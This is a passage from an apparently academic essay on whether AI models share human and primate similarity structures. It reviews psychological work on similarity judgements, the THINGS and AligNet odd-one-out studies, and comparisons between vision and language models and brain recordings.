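In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Landau and Keren raised a philosophical objection that would remain even if the models had no data in common. Two models can organize their inputs in the same way without our knowing what their internal states stand for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described this difficulty in the 1980s. Suppose some state in an animal's brain becomes active whenever it sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the state means "dog" and the animal sometimes makes a mistake. But the state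 correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it means that, the animal is never wrong. The state also correlates with a certain pattern of light on the retina, so we can't tell from correlation alone which of these it means.

The camera example has the same problem. If the first camera took all the citrus pictures in a collection, an internal state could respond to exactly those pictures, and it would be unclear whether it stood for citrus fruit or for the first camera. A hundred networks might have a state like this and agree perfectly about which pictures are neighbours, but we could not tell from their agreement whether they were tracking the fruit or the camera.

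On one widely discussed view, content depends on function. For Ruth Millikan, a state represents whatever it evolved to help the creature respond to. AI systems did not evolve, so their states would have no content on this view. Nicholas Shea holds that learning can also give a state content, if feedback has stabilized the state's role in getting things right. What the state represents depends on how later parts of the system use it. Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores cannot show that models converge on reality itself. The scores fit the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar, useful structures. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, trace how the rest of the system uses them, and show how they contribute to success and failure.

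*Plato's Key* provides some evidence about how a model uses its internal states, which no similarity score provides. Cheng and colleagues changed one identified state, and the later layers processed the borrowed state as they would process the model's own state for France. This does not settle whether the state stands for the country or for how people write about it, because the two occur together in the training text.

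Systems that act can provide a different kind of evidence, because their success depends on more than text. Li and colleagues connected the early layers of one of their prediction networks to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter, then used the combined network to plan actions in the simulation. For several pairs, it planned nearly as well as an intact network. The later layers could therefore use the other network's states for planning, although the adapter may explain part of this success.

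When two contents always occur together in training, researchers have to separate them afterwards to tell which one a state represents. In the camera example, they would photograph lemons with the second camera and hammers with the first, see which pictures activate the state, and then change the state to see whether the system sorts by fruit or by camera. They would have to do this for each pair of candidate contents, and the candidates are much harder to identify for a concept such as harm.

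## Comparing AI models with human judgements

Humans may not have a single similarity structure for AI models to share. The same person judges similarity differently in different settings, and two people who use the same word may disagree about what the thing it names resembles. Because human judgements vary in these ways, a model can match them only as closely as they match one another.

### Judgements that no map can reproduce

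Most of the comparisons described so far treat dissimilarity as a distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, showed that people's judgements don't follow the rules of distance. One of these rules is that a distance is the same in both directions. When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which of two statements they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. He also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of the countries in each pair swapped between the groups. On average, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

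Distances also have to obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tversky doubted that similarity obeys this rule either. In his example, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. A map that shows similarity as distance cannot place Cuba very close to both Jamaica and Russia while keeping those two far apart.

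Tversky proposed replacing distances with a comparison of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

Here A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity, while features that belong to only one lower it. When we ask how similar a is to b, we focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a prominence of 4, North Korea's other features 1 and China's other features 5, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, but China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

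The formula needs weights for the same reason that Watanabe's theorem does. Tversky also considered a ratio version. When α and β both equal 1, this version is the weighted measure that Blumson later used to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Tversky did not explain where the features come from. He assumed that people pick out a short list of relevant ones before they start comparing.

The asymmetry in human similarity judgements is real but often modest. In one experiment, people saw two letters in quick succession and said whether they were the same. They wrongly said yes 17.1 percent of the time when the standard letter contained the other one, as E contains F, and 12.4 percent of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky allowed that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others, so a table of distances can still be useful for describing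 human judgements, even though it leaves out the asymmetry.

### The choice of company

Context is a bigger problem. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) describes another of Tversky's experiments, in which people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Changing one of the three countries reversed the result.

| Countries to choose from | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary |
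|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland, Hungary | 49% | 36% |
| Sweden, Norway, Hungary | 14% | 60% |

People grouped Austria with Sweden when the list included Poland, because they noticed that two of the countries were communist. When the list included Norway, they noticed geography and grouped Austria with Hungary instead.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had used this kind of evidence in "The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence" (1985) to argue that similarity cannot explain why we have the concepts we do. They pointed out that plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, being able to fall, and being unable to hear. Something has to make most of these properties irrelevant, and they thought it was our theories about how things work. For example, we conclude that a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk because drunkenness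 would explain the jump, not because the guest resembles other drunk people.

This is close to Goodman's complaint about context, but Medin, Goldstone and Gentner add a worry about the experiments. Similarity ratings usually look stable and agree fairly well between people. But because the experimenters are also human, they tend to notice the same features as their participants, and they may vary only the features they expect to matter. This "hidden contract" could make similarity look more objective than it is.

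Their own view is more hopeful, because they think context changes similarity in systematic ways. They showed students ambiguous drawings, such as a shape with three clear prongs and a bump that might be a fourth. Students tended to say it had three prongs if they compared it with a three-pronged shape, and four if they compared it with a four-pronged one. Across the ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the comparison shape and 4.86 didn't. Comparing two things therefore helps determine which features count.

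If similarity depends on context, humans could still share a similarity structure by sharing a rule that takes a context and returns a similarity ordering. Whether a machine shares that rule would depend on whether its judgements shift as ours do when Norway replaces Poland among the countries being compared, which a single fixed table of distances cannot show.

### How much people differ

People disagree about similarity even in a fixed context. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked about 900 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal, then answered them all again, and gave the same answer 88 percent of the time. The researchers used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, allowing for the inconsistency in each person's answers,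 and counted people in the same group as having the same concept.

By this test, the chance that two people share a concept ranged from about 14 to 70 percent, depending on the animal. Among another 900 people who compared American politicians, it ranged from 13 to 33 percent. People typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

Two people can fall into different groups while agreeing on many of the 36 questions, and several of the questions compare two animals that are both very unlike the target, so these numbers don't mean that most people think of different birds when they hear "finch". When another set of participants judged individual features, nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. People may therefore share a category, and most of the obvious facts about it, without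 sharing a full similarity structure.

The World Color Survey asked about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 colour chips. The languages divide up the colours differently, and many have a single word for green and blue. But in *Resolving the Question of Color Naming Universals* (2003), Paul Kay and Terry Regier found that the centres of the named categories cluster around similar points across languages, far more than chance would explain. This is good evidence that people share a similarity structure for colour, but weak evidence that a machine would share it, because people everywhere have much the same eyes.

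Agreement about animals is more promising, since shared eyesight alone cannot explain it. The zoologist Ernst Mayr recorded 137 species of bird in the mountains of New Guinea and found that the local people had 136 names for them. In *The Tree of Life* (1997), Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort the mammals of their own regions into groups. The resulting taxonomies correlated with the scientific one at 0.81 for the Itza' and 0.75 for the students. Neither group learned its classification from the other, so the most likely explanation is that related mammals resemble each other in many ways that people notice.

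Broad categories vary more. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer reported in 1967 that the Kalam of New Guinea put bats in the same category as flying birds but leave out the cassowary, a large flightless bird. They see the same animals as a zoologist but give more weight to flight and to the cassowary's special place in their way of life.

### Three pictures, one choice

To compare people with models, researchers need a task that both can do. In the most widely used one, the person or model sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Picking the cucumber from an orange, a lemon and a cucumber implies that the orange and the lemon are the most alike. The third picture provides context, as Norway did for Austria, so researchers average over many third pictures to estimate how alike two things are in general.

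*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, reports 4.70 million such choices about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers looked for a short list of dimensions that would predict the choices. Each object gets a number on each dimension, which is never negative and usually close to zero. The similarity S of two objects is the inner product of their lists, and the probability that people will pair objects i and j, leaving out k, is

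exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

If an orange and a lemon have a similarity of 2, and a cucumber has a similarity of 1 to each, people should choose the cucumber as the odd one out 58 percent of the time.

The best fit had 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, such as being green, being related to plants or being a dessert. They predict 64 percent of people's choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing. No single set of predictions could do much better than about 68 percent, because people disagree with one another. So 66 weighted features capture nearly everything people have in common on this task. Watanabe's theorem requires this kind of short, unequally weighted list, though the fit doesn't show whether the list comes from the world or from the human mind.

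When the same person saw the same three pictures again, the two choices matched 86 percent of the time. This figure may be slightly too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people rather than carelessness, so the average human similarity structure is real but doesn't exactly match any one person's.

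### How close the models come

A vision model can do the same task. Researchers find the two pictures whose representations have the largest inner product and count the third as the model's choice. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, report that SigLIP, a strong model trained on images with captions, agreed with people 44.2 percent of the time. That is only about a third of the way from chance, 33.3 percent, to the 66.7 percent that they take as the limit.

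They then fitted a linear adjustment to SigLIP's representations, which stretches, shrinks and mixes its features but adds no new information about the pictures. Agreement rose to 61.7 percent, or 85 percent of the way. So, like the camera machine in the fruit example, SigLIP already had most of the features people use but weighted them differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), which used the same measure on many vision models, found that such an adjustment also helped with pictures it had not been fitted to, and with two datasets in which people had arranged pictures by similarity. This suggests that the gain did not come simply from memorizing the human answers, which is a concern because the adjustment to SigLIP has over a million fitted numbers.

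In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) examined which features models and people weight differently. They fitted dimensions to 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier that neuroscientists often use, and got 70 for the network, compared with 68 for people. Raters who did not know whether a dimension came from the network or from people judged whether it was about meaning, such as being an animal, or appearance, such as being round. The human dimensions were mainly about meaning, while most of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

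The network's table of similarities had a correlation of 0.55 with the table from people. Some individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could be misleading. The network had a dimension that looked like "animal", yet some animals scored very low on it, and some cages and pieces of mesh scored high. The network and people also sometimes made the same choice for different reasons. This qualifies the finding that the dimensions most widely shared among 162 vision models are ones people can recognize, because a dimension may look human in its highest-scoring pictures and still sort other pictures differently.

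Language models can answer the odd-one-out question in words. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and Wen (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from a language model and a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. They again found 66 dimensions, which were mostly interpretable and grouped objects into familiar categories. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of models trained only on text to predict over 450,000 human choices, and concluded that these representations capture human similarity judgements.

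A model can therefore arrange objects largely as humans do without being trained on pictures. But text is full of statements that lizards are animals and hammers are tools, so a language model can learn the human arrangement from what people have written, without finding it in the world.

### Teaching models the broad categories

In Google DeepMind's AligNet project, published in November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at where vision models go wrong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on things like texture and background colour.

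The team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using three types of question. Broad questions showed three pictures, each from a different category, fine questions showed three from the same category, and boundary questions showed two from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of questions on which models chose the same picture as most people.

| Type of question | Vision models as released | After AligNet training | One person against the others |
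|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On broad questions, the worst model was barely better than guessing. Models did best on boundary questions, which resemble the classification tasks many of them were trained for. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the models as capturing similarities between closely related things but not the broader order. The evidence that models miss the broader order is stronger than the evidence that they capture close similarities, because most of them also did poorly on fine questions.

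The team used the adjusted version of SigLIP as a stand-in for people, because the THINGS choices cover too few pictures and models retrained on those choices would have memorized them. They used it to sort over a million photographs into 500 clusters, then drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. SigLIP estimated how likely people would be to choose each picture, and the team trained other models to give the same estimates.

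After this training, the models agreed with the majority on broad questions more often than individual people did. Five people answered each question, and the team compared each person with the majority of the other four but each model with the majority of all five. The majority of five is a steadier target, so the models' higher agreement doesn't mean that they are more humanlike than people. The models also became unsure about the questions that people found hard. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times on broad questions rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

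Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two multimodal language models, had the same problem as the models that see only pictures. They did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models with AligNet training. Both are now well over a year old, and newer models may do better. In October 2026, E, Du and colleagues trained multimodal models directly on the 66 human dimensions (*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*). This also brought the models closer to human judgements, and they stayed competitive on standard tests.

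### Did the models learn about people or about the world?

AligNet seems at first to be evidence against a similarity structure fixed by the world. The models in the study had already seen enormous numbers of photographs, yet one of them placed lizards close to plants and fruit, which have similar colours and textures, and grouped them with other animals only after learning from human choices. AligNet training also made the models' similarity structures much more alike, but this isn't evidence that they converged on reality, because they were all trained to match the same teacher model.

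One reason to doubt this reading is that a linear adjustment was enough to turn SigLIP into a good teacher model. Its representations already contained the features that separate animals from plants, and human judgements were needed only to set how much those features matter. But a linear adjustment could also pick out many other groupings, including pictures from the same camera, so this shows that the human structure was available, not that it was privileged.

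The other reason is that the human weights made the models better at other tasks. When the models learned a new category from a single example, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. They also performed better when the test pictures differed from the training pictures, for instance when they had learned a category from some of its subtypes and had to recognize others. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Improvements this large would be surprising if the human ordering were as arbitrary as alphabetical order.

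However, people also wrote the answers to these tests. If a model has to recognize new kinds of animal after seeing a few others, it has an advantage if it has learned what people call an animal, whether or not "animal" marks a real division in nature. A more informative test would use predictions that don't depend on human categories, such as which things in a photograph will move by themselves, rot or break when dropped. If human-like weights improved those predictions too, that would be much stronger evidence that the weights reflect real structure in the world.

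There is good reason to expect that a learner with experience beyond photographs would find the human similarity structure. A lizard, like a dog and unlike a leaf, has muscles, nerves and a need for food, and these properties occur together for the kind of causal reason that Boyd described. A still photograph shows very little of this. People learn it by watching animals run away, eat and die. The AligNet results therefore count heavily against the idea that any capable learner will find the human structure in photographs, but only a little against the idea that a learner with wider experience would find it. More natural pictures are not enough. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on Ecoset, a collection designed to reflect the objects that matter in everyday life, had severe difficulty matching human judgements, though these models also learned only from still photographs.

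### Abstract and moral concepts

Researchers know much less about the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as harm, fairness and consent. The THINGS pictures show objects like hammers and lemons, so a model could match every human choice about them and still understand those concepts very differently from people.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words, including abstract ones. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant each word is, how easy it is to picture, and how much it involves touch or hand movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people closely on features such as emotion, but less well on features that involve the senses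 or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's additional training on images. This training seemed to help even with touch.

The close match on emotion ratings is mildly encouraging for moral concepts, which depend less on the senses than "lemon" does. But ratings of single words provide little evidence about similarity structure. For example, "earthquake" and "betrayal" could get the same scores for unpleasantness and intensity, although a person can be blamed only for the betrayal.

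In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of how morally wrong 464 actions were and people's average ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in some of these descriptions to greatly alter their meaning. People's ratings shifted much more than the models' did. The high correlation may therefore be partly due to familiar wording.

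A model could match people's judgements of wrongness perfectly and still differ from them on which actions are similar. Two people can agree that theft and an undiscovered betrayal are equally wrong but disagree about whether the betrayal is more like theft, because it takes something from the victim, or more like a harmless secret, because the victim never suffers. Their answers would affect how they apply the concept of harm to new cases, such as an AI system that deceives someone for their own good. An odd-one-out task with three actions in place of three pictures could measure these similarity judgements in both people and models.

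People would probably also disagree more on such a task than they did on THINGS. Marti and colleagues found less agreement about politicians than about animals, and they cite earlier work in which people's moral concepts varied with their politics. A model trained to match the average answer could then learn a concept of harm that few people hold.

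## Comparing AI models with brains

Similarity judgements show what people conclude, but a model can pick the same odd one out as a person for different reasons. Brain recordings let researchers compare a model's internal states with a person's. They also allow comparisons with animals, such as monkeys, that have learned nothing from human writing.

### How to predict a brain from a model

In a typical experiment, a monkey looks at pictures while electrodes record its neurons, or a person looks at pictures in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. Researchers show an AI model the same pictures and fit the responses of each neuron or block as a weighted sum of the model's internal features. They then test how well the weighted sum predicts responses to pictures left out of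 the fitting.

For example, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, use monkeys' responses to 2,560 images. The recordings come from 88 electrodes in a middle stage of visual processing and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage important for recognizing objects. They fit the weights on 90 percent of the images, correlate the predicted and actual responses to the rest, and repeat this ten times. Language studies use a story instead of pictures. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, many of these studies match each scan with words from roughly two to eight seconds earlier.

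A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, and no model can predict this noise. Researchers estimate the noise from repeated showings and divide the model's score by the best score possible given the noise. If noise makes up 20 percent of the variation in a neuron's responses, a perfect model could predict only 80 percent, so a model that predicts 40 percent gets a score of 0.5.

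This is linear prediction, the measure on which the camera machine got a perfect score despite representing mostly sensor grain.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that were better at classifying objects also predicted IT neurons better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained from the start to predict them. In the same year as the Yamins study, Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte used RSA to compare 37 models with IT and also found that better classifiers matched it better. Even their best network fell short until they recombined and reweighted its features, much as SigLIP did with human judgements. Many neuroscientists concluded that engineers who built better vision systems would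 produce better models of the brain as a by-product.

### A small set of shared dimensions

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested whether the features that networks share with brains depend on how the networks were built. They took 48 trained networks, which differed in their random starting points, architectures or tasks, and split their internal states into more than 200,000 dimensions. They measured how well they could predict each dimension from the other networks and, separately, from the fMRI responses of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs.

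Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, but a small set scored high on both. Almost no dimension was easy to predict from brains but rare among networks. The two scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.68, whichever way the networks differed. Part of this correlation arises because the dimensions along which a network's responses vary most tend to be the most widely shared. When Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlations fell to 0.29 to 0.40, still well above chance.

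The shared dimensions reflect what photographs show, as well as edges and colours. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between photographs along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between their captions, while the 100 least shared dimensions had a correlation of zero. Untrained networks also shared dimensions with one another, but these reflected features such as broad gradients of light and matched brains much less well. Mahner and colleagues likewise found that, among their 162 vision models, those with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting both macaque IT and human similarity judgements.

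A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, called Chen and Bonner's result "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result is strong evidence that the brain-like part of a network does not depend on one particular design, but weaker evidence about the structure of the world, because the networks learned from much the same kinds of photographs. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network in a set learned to count red pixels, that useless feature would score as universal. In a preliminary test, networks trained on different image collections, such as faces, places or objects, still shared some dimensions, and these again matched brains best.

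Chen and Bonner offer two explanations for the dimensions that networks and brains share, and do not choose between them. The dimensions might be an efficient way to encode natural images, or they might correspond to the objects, materials and lighting that produce the images. Only the second explanation would mean that networks and brains represent the same divisions in the world.

### Scale, training and several senses

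Huh and colleagues speculated that brains and models are both converging on reality, as Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*. If so, improving a model should bring it closer to the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one image network, separately varying its size, the amount of training and the kind of images. All three affected how closely the network matched human brains. The largest networks, trained longest on ordinary photographs, matched best, and networks trained on satellite images or pictures of cells did worse. The effects of training and images are more informative than the effect of size, because larger networks have more features that can be used to fit brain responses.

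López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. One study found that larger language models predict brain responses better, with each doubling in size adding about the same improvement. But when another study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A third found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, predicted brain responses nearly as well as models trained on billions.

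The evidence on what models learn to do is also mixed. One study found that training models to follow many kinds of written instruction improved their scores by an average of 6 percent, but another found no significant benefit when it compared models of equal size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports convergence. I think it supports the weaker claim that language models come to share something with brains fairly early in training, and that we can't be sure further scale adds much.

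Brains combine sight, sound and language, so models that do the same might match them better. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the internal states of seven models that process video, audio and text together to predict brain responses to unfamiliar kinds of film, and its predictions were the best in a public competition. The researchers traced the match to a small subset of the models' features, and removing these weakened the predictions. Such models therefore contain a lot of information about brain responses, but the result doesn't show that combining the senses made them more brain-like. They may have done better because they received the films' soundtracks and dialogue, which a model given only the pictures would lack.

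### Better classifiers that predict neurons less well

The strongest evidence against convergence comes from neurons in monkeys. Linsley and colleagues examined results from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain. Among the best-scoring models, prediction of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex improved with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, until accuracy reached about 70 percent. Models at that level explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less.

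They found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. Of the hundreds of models they tested, 111 classified images about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

A third comparison suggests a reason for this decline. People played a game in which they marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognize the object, and Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the parts that influenced each network's answer. A network of middling accuracy again matched people best, while more accurate networks relied more on features such as background textures and even watermarks. Networks trained to use the parts that people had marked also predicted IT neurons better, so the decline is not inherent to neural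 networks.

Gokce and Schrimpf avoided some of the differences between published models by training more than 600 networks themselves, with various designs, sizes and numbers of labelled photographs. They fitted these curves to the results:

neural agreement = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural agreement = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, and behavioural agreement measures how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. The first curve levels off at 0.48, and a thousandfold increase in computation closes two thirds of the remaining gap. The second curve approaches 1, but the same increase closes only a third of the gap. Predicting a perfect behavioural match is a long extrapolation, because halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

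The two studies differ over whether agreement with neurons falls or levels off. Published models differ in many ways at once, so the decline may reflect something about recent training methods, although Linsley and colleagues found no design choice among the more accurate models that explained it. In contrast to both studies, Raugel and colleagues found that larger networks matched the brain better, but their networks learned without labels and were compared with human brain scans, which average over many neurons.

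Someone who believes that models are converging on reality could reply that models now represent it more accurately than the brain does. If primate vision represents the world imperfectly, a model that kept improving would eventually diverge from it. This reply would preserve the claim that the world fixes a similarity structure, but it would mean giving up the claim that humans share that structure with capable AI. However, watermarks are a poor example of deeper reality, because they help a network classify pictures from the web but would not help it in a forest.

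### Features that brains seem to lack

A model that predicted every neuron perfectly could still contain many features that the brain lacks. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) therefore tried to predict models' features from neurons. They used macaque IT responses to 1,320 images of things such as bears, faces and cars, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). This was harder than predicting neurons from the models, but predicting one monkey's neurons from another's worked equally well in both directions.

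*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) gives a general reason for testing mappings both from model to brain and from brain to model. Researchers can map the responses of any animal in a population onto those of any other, so a model that matched the brain should map to and from each animal as well as the animals map to each other.

Some of the features that seemed to exist only in the models may also exist in neurons that nobody recorded, because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells in IT. The comparison between monkeys doesn't rule this out, since two similar brains with similar numbers of electrodes should predict each other about equally well even if the electrodes missed these features. But Chen and Bonner also predicted networks from brains, using scans that covered the whole of visual cortex at a coarser scale, and they also found that most of the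 networks' dimensions could not be predicted from the scans.

A network can have mostly private features and still score well on similarity to a brain. Suppose a brain has five features, each with a variance of 10. A network has the same five features and 1,000 private ones, each with a variance of 0.01, and no two features are correlated.

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 |
| Predicting the brain from the network | 1.00 |
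| Predicting the network from the brain, weighted by variance | 0.83 |
| Predicting the network from the brain, counting every feature equally | 0.005 |

CKA squares the variances, so the shared features contribute 5 × 10² = 500 to the network's total, while the private ones contribute only 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 and barely affect the score. RSA usually has a similar bias, because the features that vary most have the most influence on the distances. When Chen and Bonner cut each network down to its ten or even five most widely shared dimensions, its RSA score with the brain stayed about the same or rose slightly.

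Mineault uses this point to explain how a small shared core can coexist with many features specific to one model. These private features may partly reflect poor generalization. Muzellec and Kar found that networks trained to resist slight, deliberate changes to images were easier to predict from neurons. This suggests that some private features are the fragile ones that such changes exploit.

We can't dismiss features just because they have low variance, though, since the brain has many low-variance features too. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) found that variance in human visual cortex falls off gradually over thousands of dimensions, in a pattern that is consistent across people. If the variance of the nth dimension were proportional to 1/n, for example, the first ten of 10,000 dimensions would account for 30 percent of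 the variance but 94 percent of the sum of squared variances. Because CKA weights dimensions by their squared variance, its result would depend almost entirely on those ten.

Two systems could agree on the main dimensions of their representations and still differ in similarities that people notice. In *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) chose pictures that produced extreme responses along one dimension of a person's visual cortex activity. They showed other people this group and a random group, and asked which contained more similar pictures. For 18 of the 40 dimensions tested, people chose the extreme-response group more often than chance. Some of these 18 dimensions had very little variance and no obvious theme.

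*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test that examines how each brain region relates to the others. According to the paper, models that do well on ordinary comparisons do not reproduce these relationships.

### The November 2026 debate

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they disagree about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether doing so requires modelling the body. Several groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained on large amounts of brain data. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presents one such network, which predicts how human brains respond to complex stimuli.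 A match between this kind of network and a brain is not evidence of convergence, because the network's makers trained it to match.

Mineault treats convergence as the default. If networks that learn from enough of the world tend towards the same representations, the informative cases are the differences between capable networks and brains, which may reveal the brain's particular constraints or the source of its robustness. Mineault does not think that the Platonic representation hypothesis holds exactly. If it did, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve, but the evidence from inferior temporal (IT) cortex suggests that current vision models are not on course to match the brain.

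Treating convergence as the default is a sensible way to organize research, but it does not make convergence more probable. A model that explains half the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex leaves the other half unexplained.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why Brunton is cautious. The researchers connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Worms have no legs and the combination has no biological meaning, but the fly walked very realistically because the trained network could make up for the wrong brain.

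The same worry applies, less strongly, to predicting brain activity, where researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's features to the neurons' responses. A weighted sum is much less flexible than a trained network, and researchers test it on new pictures. But the fitting can still select the few features that help predict those responses from thousands that do not.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* makes the case for including the body. Animals act and sense the results, their muscles and limbs contribute to control, and their nervous systems divide the work among specialized parts. If the brain's function depends on these things, some of the similarities humans see may come from what their bodies can do. We might group a chair with a low wall because we can sit on both, and a network without a body lacks that basis for grouping them. The experiments on vision would mostly miss this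 effect, because the monkeys keep still and look at pictures.

Part of the debate is about explanation, which requires more than a shared similarity structure. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match between language models and brains can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot by itself identify one. That seems right, but two systems could compute in entirely different ways and still represent the same things as similar. The private features and the unexplained variance are more serious problems for shared similarity than the lack of a shared mechanism.

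### What brains add to judgements

A model's agreement with brain activity is in one respect better evidence of an objective similarity structure than its agreement with human judgements, because it is harder to explain by copying. Written text contains few records of how people's visual cortex responds to photographs, and the networks that Chen and Bonner studied had no access to brain data. Agreement with monkey brains is even more useful, since monkeys' similarity structure cannot depend on language or on the conventions of any human culture.

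The evidence is still not independent of people, because people chose what to photograph and built the cameras to suit their own eyes. Raugel and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs are more brain-like than networks trained on satellite images, as we would expect if some of the agreement came from those choices. Adding monkeys to the comparison removes the influence of culture but not of the body or the senses, because monkeys share most of our visual system and much of our evolutionary history.

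Animals with a very different history would be a better test. An octopus has large eyes like ours, but its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only very simple eyes. If networks trained on underwater video had the same dimensions in common with octopuses as with people, shared ancestry would be unlikely to explain the match. Chen and Bonner suggest comparing more species, though they have mammals in mind.

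Brain recordings also show that matching judgements can overstate how similar AI models and brains are. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks' mistakes keep becoming more like those of primates after their internal activity has stopped doing so. A developer who checked only the answers would conclude that the networks were steadily coming to see as humans do. This matters most in cases unlike any that have been checked, where features that have made no difference so far could start to affect the answers.

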